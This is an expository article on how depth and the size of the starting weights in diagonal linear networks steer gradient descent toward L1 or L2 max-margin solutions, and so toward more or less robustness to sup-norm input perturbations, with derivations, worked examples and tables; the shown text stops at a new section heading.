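# How depth and initialization scale in diagonal linear networks affect robustness to sup-norm perturbations

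## Sup-norm robustness of a linear classifier, and the diagonal network

A diagonal linear network is a small mathematical model of a neural network. Like an ordinary linear classifier, it multiplies each input feature by a weight and adds up the results, but each weight is a product of several numbers, and training adjusts those numbers rather than the weight itself. Deep learning theorists study the model because its mathematics is tractable and it is about the simplest one in which training settings, such as the size of the starting values, change what gradient descent learns.

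Those settings should affect robustness to small perturbations of the input. A sup-norm (or L-infinity) perturbation changes each input coordinate by at most a radius ε. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, motivate this measure by the limited precision of real inputs. Digital images often use 8 bits per pixel, which discards detail finer than 1/255 of the dynamic range, so a classifier should not respond differently when every pixel changes by less than that. A linear classifier is more robust to sup-norm perturbations when the sum of the absolute values of its weights is smaller relative to its margin. Gradient descent on a diagonal network can end at weights with a small sum of absolute values, a small sum of squares, or somewhere in between.

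### The most robust linear classifier

Each point in the training set has a vector x of d features and a label y, either +1 or −1. A linear classifier with weight vector w and no intercept predicts the sign of the score w·x, the sum of the products w_i x_i. The prediction is correct exactly when y(w·x) is positive. Multiplying w by a positive constant changes the scores but not the predictions, so the predicted class depends only on the direction of w. The data are linearly separable when some w classifies every training point correctly, which is usually the case when there are more features than points.

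Now add a perturbation δ whose coordinates all lie between −ε and ε. The score becomes

y(w·(x + δ)) = y(w·x) + Σ y w_i δ_i.

The i-th term of the sum cannot fall below −ε|w_i|, and it reaches that value when δ_i = −ε y sign(w_i). Because the sup norm limits each coordinate separately, an attacker can choose the worst value in all coordinates at once. The lowest score within radius ε is therefore

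y(w·x) − ε‖w‖₁,

where ‖w‖₁, the L1 norm, is the sum of the absolute values |w_i|. The point keeps its class under every perturbation of radius ε as long as ε stays below y(w·x)/‖w‖₁. For a whole training set the most exposed point decides, and the sup-norm margin of w is the smallest y(w·x) over the set, divided by ‖w‖₁. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) writes out the attack for a single input: shifting every coordinate by 2|w·x|/‖w‖₁ in the harmful direction turns the score into its exact negative.

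Scaling w by a positive constant doesn't change its sup-norm margin, so we can fix the smallest y(w·x) on the training set at 1. The margin is then 1/‖w‖₁. The linear classifier with the largest sup-norm margin on the training set is therefore the w with the smallest L1 norm among those with y(w·x) at least 1 on every training point. This w is called the L1 max-margin classifier.

The same argument works for other ways of measuring a perturbation. Every norm has a dual norm, whose value at w is the largest that w·δ can be when δ has size at most 1. The worst perturbation of radius ε lowers the score by ε times the dual norm of w. The L1 norm is the dual of the sup norm. The L2 norm (Euclidean length) is its own dual, so the L2 max-margin classifier, the separating w with the smallest L2 norm under the same constraints, is the best one against perturbations of limited Euclidean length. Faghri,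 Gowal and colleagues (2021) take the general result from earlier work on robust optimization in *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias* and add that the most robust classifier need not be unique. This general result is about training points. Tsilivis, Frank and colleagues (2024) show in *The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization* that on unseen data a small L1 norm helps for some distributions and not for others.

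Sup-norm attacks are effective because they combine small changes across many features. If the d weights have average magnitude m, the worst perturbation moves the score by εmd, which grows with d although no coordinate moves by more than ε. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression, which is a linear classifier, to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate was 1.6% on clean images and 99% under the worst perturbation of radius 0.25, with pixel values from 0 to 1. Random noise of the same size does far less harm. If every coordinate moves by +ε or −ε at random, the contributions mostly cancel and the score shifts by about ε‖w‖₂, so a classifier can look stable under noise and still have a small sup-norm margin.

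### What gradient descent does with plain weights

Training minimizes a loss that is low when the scores are right, such as the exponential loss exp(−y(w·x)) or the logistic loss log(1 + exp(−y(w·x))). Both approach zero as y(w·x) grows but never reach it. The average loss over the training set is L(w). Gradient descent repeatedly moves the weights a small step against the gradient of L, and gradient flow, dw/dt = −∇L(w), is its limit as the step size goes to zero.

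On separable data, the loss alone does not determine a classifier. Multiplying any separating w by ever larger constants drives L to zero. When d is at least 2, there are also infinitely many separating directions, because the conditions y(w·x) > 0 still hold after any small enough change to w. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (Vardi, 2022) points out that some of these directions generalize well and others do not. The weights grow without bound during training, and their direction determines the classifier. A training method's implicit bias is its tendency towards some solutions over others that fit the data equally well.

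Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) showed in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that gradient descent directly on w converges in direction to the L2 max-margin classifier, on any separable dataset and from any starting point. The theorem covers the exponential and logistic losses and requires a fixed step size below a known bound, which for the exponential loss also depends on the starting point.

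With the exponential loss, each training point contributes the vector yx to the update, multiplied by exp(−y(w·x)). As w grows, the differences between the values of y(w·x) grow too, so the points with the smallest values dominate the update. In the long run, w is a combination of the vectors yx for these points, with non-negative coefficients, plus a lower-order remainder. This is the optimality condition for minimizing the L2 norm subject to y(w·x) ≥ 1. The L2 norm comes from the gradient step, which is based on Euclidean distance, rather than from the loss.

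Convergence to the L2 max-margin direction is slow. Soudry and colleagues show that the loss falls like 1/t in the number of steps t, but for almost every dataset the distance between the current direction and the max-margin direction shrinks only like 1/log t. Halving that distance requires roughly squaring the number of steps. If one adds an intercept as a constant extra feature, the implicit bias penalizes it too, so the limit differs from the standard support vector machine.

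### A worked example

Consider a training set with a single point, x = (1, 0.1, ..., 0.1), labeled +1, which has one strong feature and one hundred weak ones. Every gradient is a multiple of x, so gradient descent on plain weights, starting from zero, moves along x from the first step. The L2 max-margin classifier is x divided by its squared length, 1 + 100 × 0.01 = 2, so its first weight is 0.5 and the other hundred are 0.05.

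The L1 max-margin classifier puts all its weight on the strong feature, because a unit of weight there raises the score by 1, while a unit on any weak feature raises it by only 0.1 and adds the same amount to the L1 norm.

| | L2 max-margin classifier | L1 max-margin classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on the strong feature | 0.5 | 1 |
| Weight on each weak feature | 0.05 | 0 |
| Score w·x | 1 | 1 |
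| L1 norm of w | 5.5 | 1 |
| Sup-norm margin | 2/11, about 0.18 | 1 |
| Euclidean margin | √2, about 1.41 | 1 |

In the L2 solution, the hundred weak features together contribute half of the score, 100 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.5. They also account for 5 of the 5.5 units of L1 norm, and so for ten elevenths of the drop in score that a sup-norm attacker can cause. Lowering every coordinate by 0.2 reduces the strong feature to 0.8 and each weak feature from 0.1 to −0.1. The L2 solution's score then falls to 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1, which flips the class, while the L1 solution's score remains positive at 0.8. Under Euclidean perturbations, the L2 solution is more robust because it spreads the weight across features.

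### How large the gap can be

The sup-norm margin of the L2 max-margin classifier is never smaller than the best possible one by more than a factor of √d. The proof needs two inequalities that hold for every vector w:

‖w‖₂ ≤ ‖w‖₁ ≤ √d ‖w‖₂.

The left one holds because squaring the sum of the absolute values gives the sum of squares plus cross terms that are never negative. The right one is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, applied to the absolute values |w_i| and a vector of d ones. Write v for the L2 max-margin classifier and z for an L1 max-margin classifier. Then

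‖v‖₁ ≤ √d ‖v‖₂ ≤ √d ‖z‖₂ ≤ √d ‖z‖₁.

The middle step, ‖v‖₂ ≤ ‖z‖₂, follows from the definition of v because z also satisfies y(z·x) ≥ 1 on every training point. The two sup-norm margins are 1/‖v‖₁ and 1/‖z‖₁, and the bound follows.

With a little more work one gets the exact worst case. The vectors that satisfy the constraints form a convex set, and v is its closest point to the origin, which implies v·z ≥ ‖v‖₂². On the other side, v·z is at most the largest |v_i| times ‖z‖₁. Together these give

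‖v‖₁/‖z‖₁ ≤ ‖v‖₁ · max|v_i| / ‖v‖₂².

We can scale v so that its largest entry is 1. For a given sum of the other entries, the right-hand side is largest when they all equal the same value c, which makes it (1 + (d−1)c)/(1 + (d−1)c²). The maximum of this expression is (1 + √d)/2, at c = 1/(1 + √d).

So the true worst-case factor is about half of √d, which still grows without limit as features are added. For 101 features it is 5.52. The worked example has a factor of 5.5, so it is close to the worst case and not typical. For example, on a single data point whose entries are all equal, the L2 solution already has the best sup-norm margin.

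Faghri and colleagues found the same pattern in less contrived data when they trained linear classifiers on synthetic separable data with more features than points. Coordinate descent, which changes one weight at a time and has an implicit bias towards the L1 solution, reached the largest robust radius against sup-norm attacks. Gradient descent reached a smaller radius, and the gap widened as the ratio of features to points rose. Their three random seeds and synthetic data are enough to confirm the direction of the effect but provide little evidence of its size on real problems.

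### The diagonal linear network

The model of interest keeps gradient descent and changes what it acts on. A diagonal linear network of depth D has two vectors of trained parameters, u₊ and u₋, each with d entries, and computes the score w·x with

w = u₊^D − u₋^D,

where the powers act coordinate by coordinate. The depth D is the number of trained factors that multiply to form each predictor weight. At D = 1 the model is an ordinary linear classifier in all but name; the interesting cases begin at D = 2. Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, analysed depth 2 in detail for regression, and Moroshko, Woodworth and colleagues (2020), in *Implicit Bias in Deep Linear Classification*, took the general form above to classification. The model is still under study: *Gradient Flow Dynamics and Implicit Bias of Diagonal Linear Networks*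 (2026) treats the limit of infinitesimal starting weights.

The model is called diagonal because, when it is drawn as a network, the weight matrices between layers have nonzero entries only on the diagonal. The network has D − 1 hidden layers of 2d units and no nonlinearity. The first hidden layer receives the d inputs and their negations, each later hidden unit connects to a single unit in the layer before, and the output unit adds everything up. Each layer has its own weights, 2dD in total. If all layers start with the same weights, their weights stay equal to each other throughout training, because the gradient for each factor is the product of the other factors times a common term, so equal factors get equal gradients. One shared vector raised to the power D therefore follows the same path, at a different speed.

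The network uses a second parameter set, whose term is subtracted from u^D, partly so that weights can take either sign. For even D, the entries of u^D cannot be negative, so a model with u alone could never give a feature a negative weight.

Experiments on the size of the starting weights should vary that size without changing the initial classifier, which is possible with two sets of weights. With a single set, the only way to start at w = 0 is u = 0, where every gradient vanishes if D ≥ 2. Woodworth and colleagues note that this point is a saddle from which gradient flow never escapes. With two sets, every entry of u₊ and u₋ can start at a common value α, the initialization scale. Every coordinate of the starting predictor is then α^D − α^D = 0 for any α, but the gradients with respect to u₊ and u₋ are generally nonzero, so training can begin.

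A diagonal network can represent the same classifiers as a plain linear model. Every choice of u₊ and u₋ yields some vector w, so the network always computes a linear function. Conversely, for any target w, we can set the i-th entry of u₊ to |w_i|^(1/D) and that of u₋ to zero when w_i is positive or zero, and swap the two values when it is negative. The network then computes w·x. Tsilivis and colleagues describe the depth-2 version as a reparameterized linear model with unchanged expressive power. The best attainable sup-norm margin on a training set is therefore the same for a plain linear model and for a diagonal network of any depth, so any difference in robustness must come from training.

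The chain rule shows where that difference enters. Gradient flow on u₊ and u₋ moves the predictor weights according to

dw_i/dt = −D² (u₊,i^(2D−2) + u₋,i^(2D−2)) ∂L/∂w_i,

whereas plain weights follow dw_i/dt = −∂L/∂w_i. Each coordinate thus has its own speed, which depends on the current size of its parameters. Multiplying layers together does not by itself change the solution: in a fully connected linear network of any depth, as Vardi recounts, gradient flow that drives the loss to zero still converges in direction to the L2 max-margin classifier. The diagonal wiring is what ties the speed of each weight to its own size.

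At the start, all coordinates have the same speed factor, 2D²α^(2D−2), so the network first moves in the same direction as a plain linear model. In the worked example, the weight on the strong feature at first grows ten times as fast as the weight on each weak feature. Its entry in u₊ then becomes larger than the others, which makes its speed factor larger too, and the ratio of the strong weight to each weak weight rises above ten. How far it rises depends on α and on how long training runs.

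## How the size of the starting weights selects the solution in regression

The effect of α is easiest to see in regression, where the labels are real numbers and the loss is the squared error. Unlike in classification, training converges to a finite w, so the final solution does not depend on training time. At depth 2, an exact formula describes this solution for every α.

Let X be the matrix whose n rows are the training inputs, and y the vector of their n targets. When there are more features than points and the inputs are linearly independent, infinitely many w fit the data exactly, meaning Xw = y. Vardi notes that with plain weights, gradient flow converges to the exact fit closest to the starting point in Euclidean distance. If it starts at w = 0, this is the fit with the smallest L2 norm. A diagonal network also starts at w = 0 but generally ends at a different exact fit, which depends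 on α.

### Robustness of a regression fit

A regression model has no class to flip, so its robustness is a matter of how much a perturbation can increase its error. As in classification, a sup-norm perturbation of radius ε can move w·x by up to ε‖w‖₁, and here an attacker chooses the direction that adds to the existing error. The worst squared error is therefore

(|y − w·x| + ε‖w‖₁)².

*Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues, 2023) bases its analysis on this formula. When w fits a training point exactly, the formula reduces to ε²‖w‖₁². Among exact fits, the one with the smallest L1 norm is therefore the most robust on the training set at every radius. Because the targets fix the scale of w, robustness depends on the L1 norm itself rather than on its size relative to a margin.

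Ribeiro and colleagues prove that, up to a threshold radius that depends on the data, the exact fit with the smallest L1 norm minimizes the average worst-case squared error over all w. At these radii, an inexact fit with a smaller L1 norm does no better. On new inputs the ordinary error is no longer zero, so the worst-case error depends on both accuracy and the L1 norm. For the exact fit with the smallest L2 norm, their upper bound on the extra error from sup-norm attacks on new inputs grows with √d.

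If a smaller α leads a diagonal network to an exact fit with a smaller L1 norm ‖w‖₁, it also makes the fit more robust on the training set.

### Parameters that grow in proportion to their size

Take the loss L(w) = ½‖Xw − y‖² and a network of depth 2, so that w = u₊² − u₋². The vector y − Xw holds the residuals, the errors that remain on the training points. By the chain rule, gradient flow changes the parameters according to

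du₊/dt = 2u₊ ∘ Xᵀ(y − Xw),

du₋/dt = −2u₋ ∘ Xᵀ(y − Xw),

where ∘ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. The i-th entry of Xᵀ(y − Xw) measures how strongly feature i correlates with the residuals. Each parameter grows or shrinks at a rate proportional to its own size, like a bank balance under compound interest, and the correlation sets the interest rate.

Equations of this kind have exponential solutions. Let r(t) be the accumulated residuals, the integral of y − Xw from time 0 to t. Then

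u₊ = α exp(2Xᵀr) and u₋ = α exp(−2Xᵀr),

and squaring and subtracting gives

w = α²(exp(4Xᵀr) − exp(−4Xᵀr)) = 2α² sinh(4Xᵀr).

This formula comes from Woodworth and colleagues. The constants 2 and 4 are for a loss with a factor of ½ in front; a different factor changes only the speed of training.

The hyperbolic sine is nearly linear close to zero and exponential further out. While the entries of 4Xᵀr are small, w is approximately 8α²Xᵀr, a combination of the training inputs, as with plain weights. Once the entries are large, a modest difference between two entries of Xᵀr produces a large ratio between the corresponding weights. A small α requires large entries because the sinh is multiplied by 2α², and w must still be large enough to fit the targets.

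### The penalty that training minimizes

Solving the formula for the accumulated residuals gives

arcsinh(w_i/(2α²)) = 4(Xᵀr)_i.

The left-hand side is the derivative with respect to w_i of the function

Q(w) = α² Σ q(w_i/α²), with q(z) = 2 − √(4 + z²) + z·arcsinh(z/2),

which is the Q penalty for depth 2. At every moment of training, the gradient of Q is therefore Xᵀ applied to the vector 4r.

This is enough to identify the end point. The second derivative of q is 1/√(4 + z²), which is positive, so Q is strictly convex and lies above its tangents. Suppose training ends at w with Xw = y, and let v be any other exact fit. Then

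Q(v) > Q(w) + ∇Q(w)·(v − w) = Q(w) + 4r·(Xv − Xw) = Q(w).

The last step holds because Xv and Xw both equal y. So gradient flow ends at the exact fit with the smallest Q, although the loss does not include Q.

Woodworth and colleagues assume that training reaches zero error. At depth 2, this follows whenever the inputs are linearly independent. In every coordinate, the exponents of u₊ and u₋ cancel when the two are multiplied, so their product stays at α² and u₊² + u₋² is at least 2α². Each predictor weight therefore moves at a speed of at least 8α² times the size of its loss gradient, and the loss decays at least exponentially.

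The limits of the penalty come from expanding q. For small z, q(z) ≈ z²/4. If α² is large compared with the weights that the fit needs, then

Q(w) ≈ ‖w‖₂²/(4α²),

and training ends near the smallest-L2 fit. Each parameter changes little relative to its starting value, so the network behaves like its linearization at the start. This is the kernel regime.

For large z, q(z) ≈ |z| log|z| − |z| + 2. Substituting z = w_i/α² and dividing by log(1/α²) gives

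Q(w)/log(1/α²) ≈ ‖w‖₁ + Σ |w_i|(log|w_i| − 1)/log(1/α²).

As α goes to zero, the correction vanishes and only the L1 norm remains. This is the rich regime, in which the parameters change a lot relative to their starting values.

Whether α is small or large depends only on the ratio of α² to the predictor weights. Multiplying every target by 100 has the same effect on the solution as dividing α by 10, except that it also makes the solution 100 times larger.

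### The worked example at different scales

Give the single training point of the earlier example, x = (1, 0.1, ..., 0.1) with one hundred weak features, the regression target 1. The accumulated residual r is then a single number, and the condition w·x = 1 becomes

2α²(sinh(4r) + 10 sinh(0.4r)) = 1.

Solving it numerically for several values of α gives these end points:

| α | Weight on the strong feature | Weight on each weak feature | L1 norm of w |
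|---|---|---|---|
| α → ∞ | 0.5 | 0.05 | 5.5 |
| 1 | 0.503 | 0.0497 | 5.48 |
| 0.3 | 0.641 | 0.0359 | 4.23 |
| 0.1 | 0.907 | 0.0093 | 1.84 |
| 0.01 | 0.998 | 0.0002 | 1.02 |
| α → 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

All of these fits have zero error on the clean point. Under the worst perturbation of radius 0.1, the absolute error is 0.55 for α = 1 and 0.10 for α = 0.01.

At α = 0.01, u₊² on the strong feature must grow from 0.0001 to about 1, a factor of about 10,000. The weak features correlate with the residual one tenth as strongly, so their growth exponent is one tenth as large, and their u₊² grows by a factor of only about 2.5 in the same time. By then the strong feature has removed the residual, so all growth stops. At α = 1, the parameters start so large that a small relative change is enough to fit the target. Training fits the target before exponential growth can widen the gap between features, so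 the strong weight ends only about ten times as large as each weak one.

Growth in proportion to size therefore favours a few large weights when the weights have a long way to grow. *Gradient Flow Dynamics and Implicit Bias of Diagonal Linear Networks* explains this with a distance-speed argument, using a three-layer network as an example. The time a feature needs to become significant is a distance, which depends on its starting values, divided by a speed, which depends on its correlation with the error. The feature with the shortest time grows first.

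### The same process as mirror descent

Differentiating the arcsinh relation with respect to time shows that

d∇Q(w)/dt = −4∇L(w).

The gradient of the loss updates ∇Q(w) directly, and w changes as a result. This is the continuous-time form of mirror descent. *Basic Inequalities for First-Order Optimization with Applications to Statistical Risk Analysis* (2025) describes mirror descent as a generalization of gradient descent that replaces Euclidean distance with a Bregman divergence. The Bregman divergence of a convex function φ between points a and b is φ(a) − φ(b) − ∇φ(b)·(a − b), the gap at a between φ and its tangent at b. For φ = ½‖w‖₂², it is half the squared Euclidean distance, and mirror descent becomes gradient descent.

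Training the diagonal network therefore leads to the exact fit closest to the start in the Bregman divergence of Q, whereas training plain weights leads to the one closest in Euclidean distance. When the start is w = 0, the Bregman divergence is simply Q(w), because Q and its gradient are both zero there.

To see how α sets the geometry, write the motion of a single weight as

dw_i/dt = −4√(w_i² + 4α⁴) ∂L/∂w_i.

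Weights well below 2α² all move with the same speed factor, 8α², as in gradient descent, while the speed factor for weights well above 2α² is proportional to their size. Ghai, Hazan and Singer (2019), in *Exponentiated Gradient Meets Gradient Descent*, studied an algorithm based on this geometry under the name hypentropy. Its parameter β, which equals 2α² here, shifts the divergence from squared Euclidean distance when β is large to relative entropy when it is small. In *A Continuous-Time Mirror Descent Approach to Sparse Phase Retrieval* (2020), β/2 is likewise the starting size in an equivalent algorithm that multiplies weights instead of adding to them.

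Woodworth and colleagues found that gradient flow does not generally find the parameters u₊ and u₋ closest to their starting values among all those that fit the data. Minimizing that distance gives a penalty with the same L2 and L1 limits as gradient flow's, but the two penalties differ in between, and the distance-based one approaches the L1 norm much faster as α shrinks.

They also let the features start at different sizes. If feature i starts at αs_i, its term in Q contains α²s_i² instead of α². In the kernel regime, this produces a weighted L2 norm, Σ w_i²/s_i² up to a constant, so the solution puts more weight on features that start larger. In the rich limit, the penalty is the plain L1 norm regardless of the s_i. *On the Implicit Bias of Initialization Shape* (Azulay, Moroshko and colleagues, 2021) shows that starting the two layers at unequal sizes also leads to an arcsinh formula.

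### How small α has to be

The correction to the L1 norm shrinks only like 1/log(1/α²). For the penalty to be within a relative tolerance τ of the L1 norm, log(1/α²) must be of order 1/τ. This means α² must be of order exp(−1/τ), so halving τ requires squaring α².

Woodworth and colleagues prove sufficient conditions on α, valid for every dataset, for the solution to come close to the minimum L2 or L1 norm. In the worked example, an α of about 6 guarantees a squared L2 norm within 10% of its minimum. Guaranteeing an L1 norm within 10% of its minimum requires an α below exp(−1010), about 10⁻⁴³⁹. This second condition is very pessimistic for the example, since α = 0.01 already comes within 2% in the table. They also prove a necessary condition for the penalty, rather than the solution, to approximate the L1 norm. The penalty can be proportional to the L1 norm within a factor of 1 + τ on all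 vectors only if α is below d^(−1/4 − 1/(8τ)). For 101 features, this threshold is about 0.001 for a tolerance of 10% and about 3 × 10⁻²⁶ for 1%.

Getting close to the smallest-L1 fit requires a tiny α when other features are nearly as strong as the strongest one. In a one-point dataset whose strongest feature has value 1, a feature of value ρ ends with a weight of about α^(2(1−ρ)) when α is small. For ρ = 0.1 this weight is α^1.8, which shrinks quickly as α decreases, but for ρ = 0.9 it is α^0.2, which shrinks very slowly. If all hundred weak features in the example had the value 0.9, the smallest-L2 fit would have an L1 norm of 1.11, compared with a minimum of 1, and halving that excess would require an α of about 10⁻¹⁰.

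But the network loses little robustness in that case, because a feature that is nearly as good as the best one adds little to the L1 norm when it shares the weight. In these one-point examples, a moderately small α gives most of the possible gain in robustness, and only the last few percent require an exponentially small α. Deeper networks can reach the same robustness with a larger α.

### Experiments on sparse regression

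Woodworth and colleagues tested the depth-2 theory on synthetic data with Gaussian inputs. They generated the targets from a weight vector with a few nonzero entries, all equal, and added noise. For such data, the smallest-L1 fit needs samples in proportion to the number of nonzero entries times log d, while the smallest-L2 fit needs samples in proportion to d. A network initialized with a small α should therefore predict well from far fewer samples than one initialized with a large α.

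For each sample size, they looked for the largest α at which the trained network kept its error on new data below 0.025. Near the smallest sample size at which the L1 solution works, α had to be extremely small. With only slightly more data, a much larger α was enough. They conclude that it makes sense to train at the edge of the rich regime, with the largest α that still generalizes, because training that starts near the saddle at zero is slow at first.

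They also plotted how far the L1 norm of the trained w exceeded the smallest possible value, as a function of α. This excess is what matters for sup-norm robustness on the training set, although they did not perturb any inputs. In this experiment, the minimum-L1 solution was accurate on new data because the target was sparse. A small L1 norm improves robustness on the training points whether or not the target is sparse, but if the target is dense, the minimum-L1 solution could be inaccurate on new data, which could offset the gain there.

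### Width acts like a larger starting scale

Small starting weights can still put a wide network in the kernel regime. Suppose each feature has k hidden units, so that w_i is a sum of k products a_ij b_ij, and all factors start as independent Gaussian numbers with standard deviation α. The products have random signs and largely cancel, so w_i starts at order α²√k. The speed factor of w_i is the sum of all the squares a_ij² + b_ij², which don't cancel and add up to about 2α²k. As k grows, the speed factor can therefore be large while the starting predictor is close to zero.

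Woodworth and colleagues prove that as the width k goes to infinity and the starting predictor goes to zero, gradient flow minimizes the same Q penalty with α²k/2 in place of α². Doubling the width thus has the same effect as multiplying every starting weight by √2. To approach the L1 solution, the starting weights have to shrink faster than 1/√k as the width grows.

Their theorem covers factorizing a matrix as UVᵀ from measurements that commute with each other, which includes the diagonal case. They also tested a case outside the theorem by trying to complete a 10 × 10 rank-one matrix from 60 of its entries, over a grid of widths and starting scales. The outcome changed at α²k ≈ 1. Below that value, gradient descent found a matrix with nearly the same nuclear norm as the true matrix (the nuclear norm is the sum of the singular values, the matrix counterpart of the L1 norm). Above it, the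 unobserved entries kept their starting values.

### When fitting and feature selection happen

The Q penalty describes only where training ends. *Precise Dynamics of Diagonal Linear Networks* (Nishiyama and Imaizumi, 2025) analyses the whole course of training at depth 2 with dynamical mean-field theory. This technique from statistical physics replaces the d interacting weights with one random process whose distribution matches theirs as n and d grow in proportion. The inputs are Gaussian, the targets are noisy linear functions of the inputs, and training optionally includes weight decay, a penalty of strength λ on the squared parameters.

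With large α, the network behaves like ordinary linear regression as it fits the data, which takes a time of order 1/α². When there are more features than points, it finds a dense solution that generalizes poorly on sparse targets. Training ends there unless weight decay is used. Weight decay makes the product of each weight's two parameters shrink as α²exp(−λt) instead of staying at α², as if the network had started from ever smaller values. The effect becomes visible at a time of about 2 log(α)/λ, and the network then moves to a sparse solution within a time that does not depend on α. Weight decay favours a small L1 norm because the smallest sum of squared parameters that can produce a weight w_i is proportional to |w_i|.

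Nishiyama and Imaizumi link this late switch to grokking, in which a network starts to generalize long after it has fitted its training data. Their result also implies a late gain in robustness, because the L1 norm of a large-α network would stay large until the switch. They measured training and test error but not error under perturbation, so the gain in robustness remains a prediction.

With small α, the network selects features before it fits the data. In a first phase, whose length does not depend on α, the weights stay of order α² and the loss barely changes. Some weights grow exponentially during this phase, while weight decay, if present, suppresses those whose signal is too weak. With limited data, sampling noise adds to the signal and can obscure which features matter. The loss falls later, on a time scale of log(1/α). In the limit of unlimited data, a weight with target value w*_i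 becomes active at about time 2 log(1/α)/(|w*_i| − λ) and then converges quickly, so the network learns its features one after another, from the largest target weight to the smallest.

The initial delay grows only with the logarithm of 1/α, so going from α = 10⁻² to α = 10⁻¹⁰ makes it about five times as long. But a small α also slows the end of training. Without weight decay and with more features than points, the loss approaches its limit exponentially, and Nishiyama and Imaizumi find that the rate falls as α gets smaller. Using a smaller α to lower test error on sparse targets therefore requires more training time, and the same should be true of using it to reach a smaller L1 norm.

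Their derivation of these results is heuristic. They prove the mean-field equations only for a modified network that cuts off very large parameters, and only over a fixed period of training. Simulations with 500 features agree closely with the predictions. On a gene-expression dataset with 100 samples and 200 features, the predicted test error at the end of training also matched the measured error well. Convergence rates on this dataset deviated from the theory, although training still converged more slowly for smaller α.

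## Classification: starting size against training time

In regression, α alone determines where training on a given dataset ends. In classification, the weights keep growing, so the solution also depends on how far training has gone. The training accuracy log(1/L) measures this progress, where L is the exponential loss and log is the natural logarithm. It is 0 at the start, when w = 0 and L = 1, and about 6.9 when L = 10⁻³.

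### Two results that seem to conflict

In one line of theory, a large α leads to the L2 max-margin classifier. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018) call the kernel regime lazy training. In *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, they show that almost any model enters this regime if its output starts at zero and is scaled up enough. In a diagonal network of depth D, multiplying all parameters by a constant c multiplies the score by c^D, so a larger α has the same effect as a larger output scale.

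Moroshko and colleagues adapt this theorem to the exponential loss. The predictions of the network and its linearization become identical up to any fixed time as α goes to infinity. The linearization of a diagonal network is a linear model that learns at speed 2D²α^(2D−2), so the theorem of Soudry and colleagues implies that it converges in direction to the L2 max-margin classifier.

According to the other line of theory, α does not affect the end point. Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, consider any network whose output scales as a power of its parameters. Their normalized margin is the smallest value of y times the score on the training set, divided by the parameter norm raised to that power. Once the loss is low enough to guarantee that every training point is classified correctly, a smoothed version of this margin never decreases.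 Every limiting direction of the parameters is a KKT point of minimizing ‖u‖₂, the L2 norm of all the trained parameters, subject to y times the score being at least 1 on every training point.

At depth 2, the smallest ‖u‖₂² that yields a given w is ‖w‖₁, which is also why weight decay favours a small L1 norm. The problem is therefore to minimize the L1 norm of w.

A KKT point need not be the best solution, though. For example, a parameter that equals zero satisfies its own condition however useful its feature is. *Implicit Bias of Mirror Flow on Separable Data* (2024) resolves this problem at depth 2 by proving that the direction of w converges to the max-margin classifier for a norm given by the shape of the Q penalty far from the origin. The paper studies mirror descent in continuous time, which is how training behaves when described through Q. For large weights, Q grows like |w_i| log|w_i|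 at every α, so its level sets far from the origin look like those of the L1 norm. A depth-2 network therefore approaches the L1 max-margin classifier from any finite α, provided that classifier is unique.

### The order of the limits

Both results are correct. The first fixes the time and lets α go to infinity, while the second fixes α and lets the time go to infinity. Moroshko and colleagues point out that when both go to infinity, the order of the limits determines the solution. Taking α to infinity first gives the L2 solution, and taking time to infinity first gives the L1 solution.

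This conflict does not arise in regression with the squared error. For strongly convex losses such as this one, Chizat and colleagues prove that a large enough scale keeps the network close to its linearization throughout training, provided the linearization can fit the targets. The exponential loss is not strongly convex, since it flattens as it approaches zero. The weights must also keep growing to reduce it, so they eventually exceed any starting value.

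The running example shows this exactly. The sinh formula from regression carries over to classification if exp(−y(w·x)), multiplied by the label, replaces the residual. With the single training point x = (1, 0.1, ..., 0.1), labeled +1, the depth-2 network has

w = 2α² sinh(s·x),

where the number s starts at zero and grows throughout training. Because L = exp(−w·x), the value of s at a given loss follows from

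2α²(sinh(s) + 10 sinh(0.1s)) = log(1/L).

The sup-norm margin is w·x divided by ‖w‖₁, which gives

(sinh(s) + 10 sinh(0.1s)) / (sinh(s) + 100 sinh(0.1s)).

So α and L affect the margin only through the ratio log(1/L)/α². If α is fixed and L goes to zero, the ratio goes to infinity and the margin approaches 1, the value for the L1 solution. If L is fixed and α goes to infinity, the ratio goes to zero and the margin approaches 2/11, or 0.18, the value for the L2 solution. Solving the equation numerically gives the values in between:

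| α | Margin at L = 10⁻¹ | at L = 10⁻³ | at L = 10⁻¹⁰ | at L = 10⁻³⁰⁰ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| 1 | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.85 |
| 0.1 | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.996 |
| 0.01 | 0.991 | 0.996 | 0.999 | 0.9999 |

At a loss of 10⁻³, the network with α = 0.1 has a sup-norm margin of 0.85. With α = 1, the loss must fall to 10⁻³⁰⁰ to reach the same margin, and with α = 10 it must fall to 10⁻³⁰⁰⁰⁰. A loss of 10⁻³⁰⁰ is close to the smallest positive number that standard double-precision arithmetic can represent, and 10⁻³⁰⁰⁰⁰ is too small to represent.

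The equation for s is the regression condition with the target log(1/L) instead of 1. Training a classifier from a starting size of α to loss L gives the same direction as fitting the target 1 in regression from a starting size of α/√log(1/L). The effective starting size therefore shrinks as training continues, but very slowly.

Chizat and colleagues' rule of thumb for the squared loss is that training is lazy when the distance to the target, times the size of the model's second derivative, is small compared with the squared size of its first derivative. In the running example at depth 2, with log(1/L) as the target, the ratio of the first quantity to the second is log(1/L)/(8α²). At L = 10⁻³ this is about 0.009 for α = 10, 0.9 for α = 1 and 86 for α = 0.1. This matches the table, where the margin has barely begun to rise at α = 1 and is most of the way up at α = 0.1.

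### Theorems for any number of points

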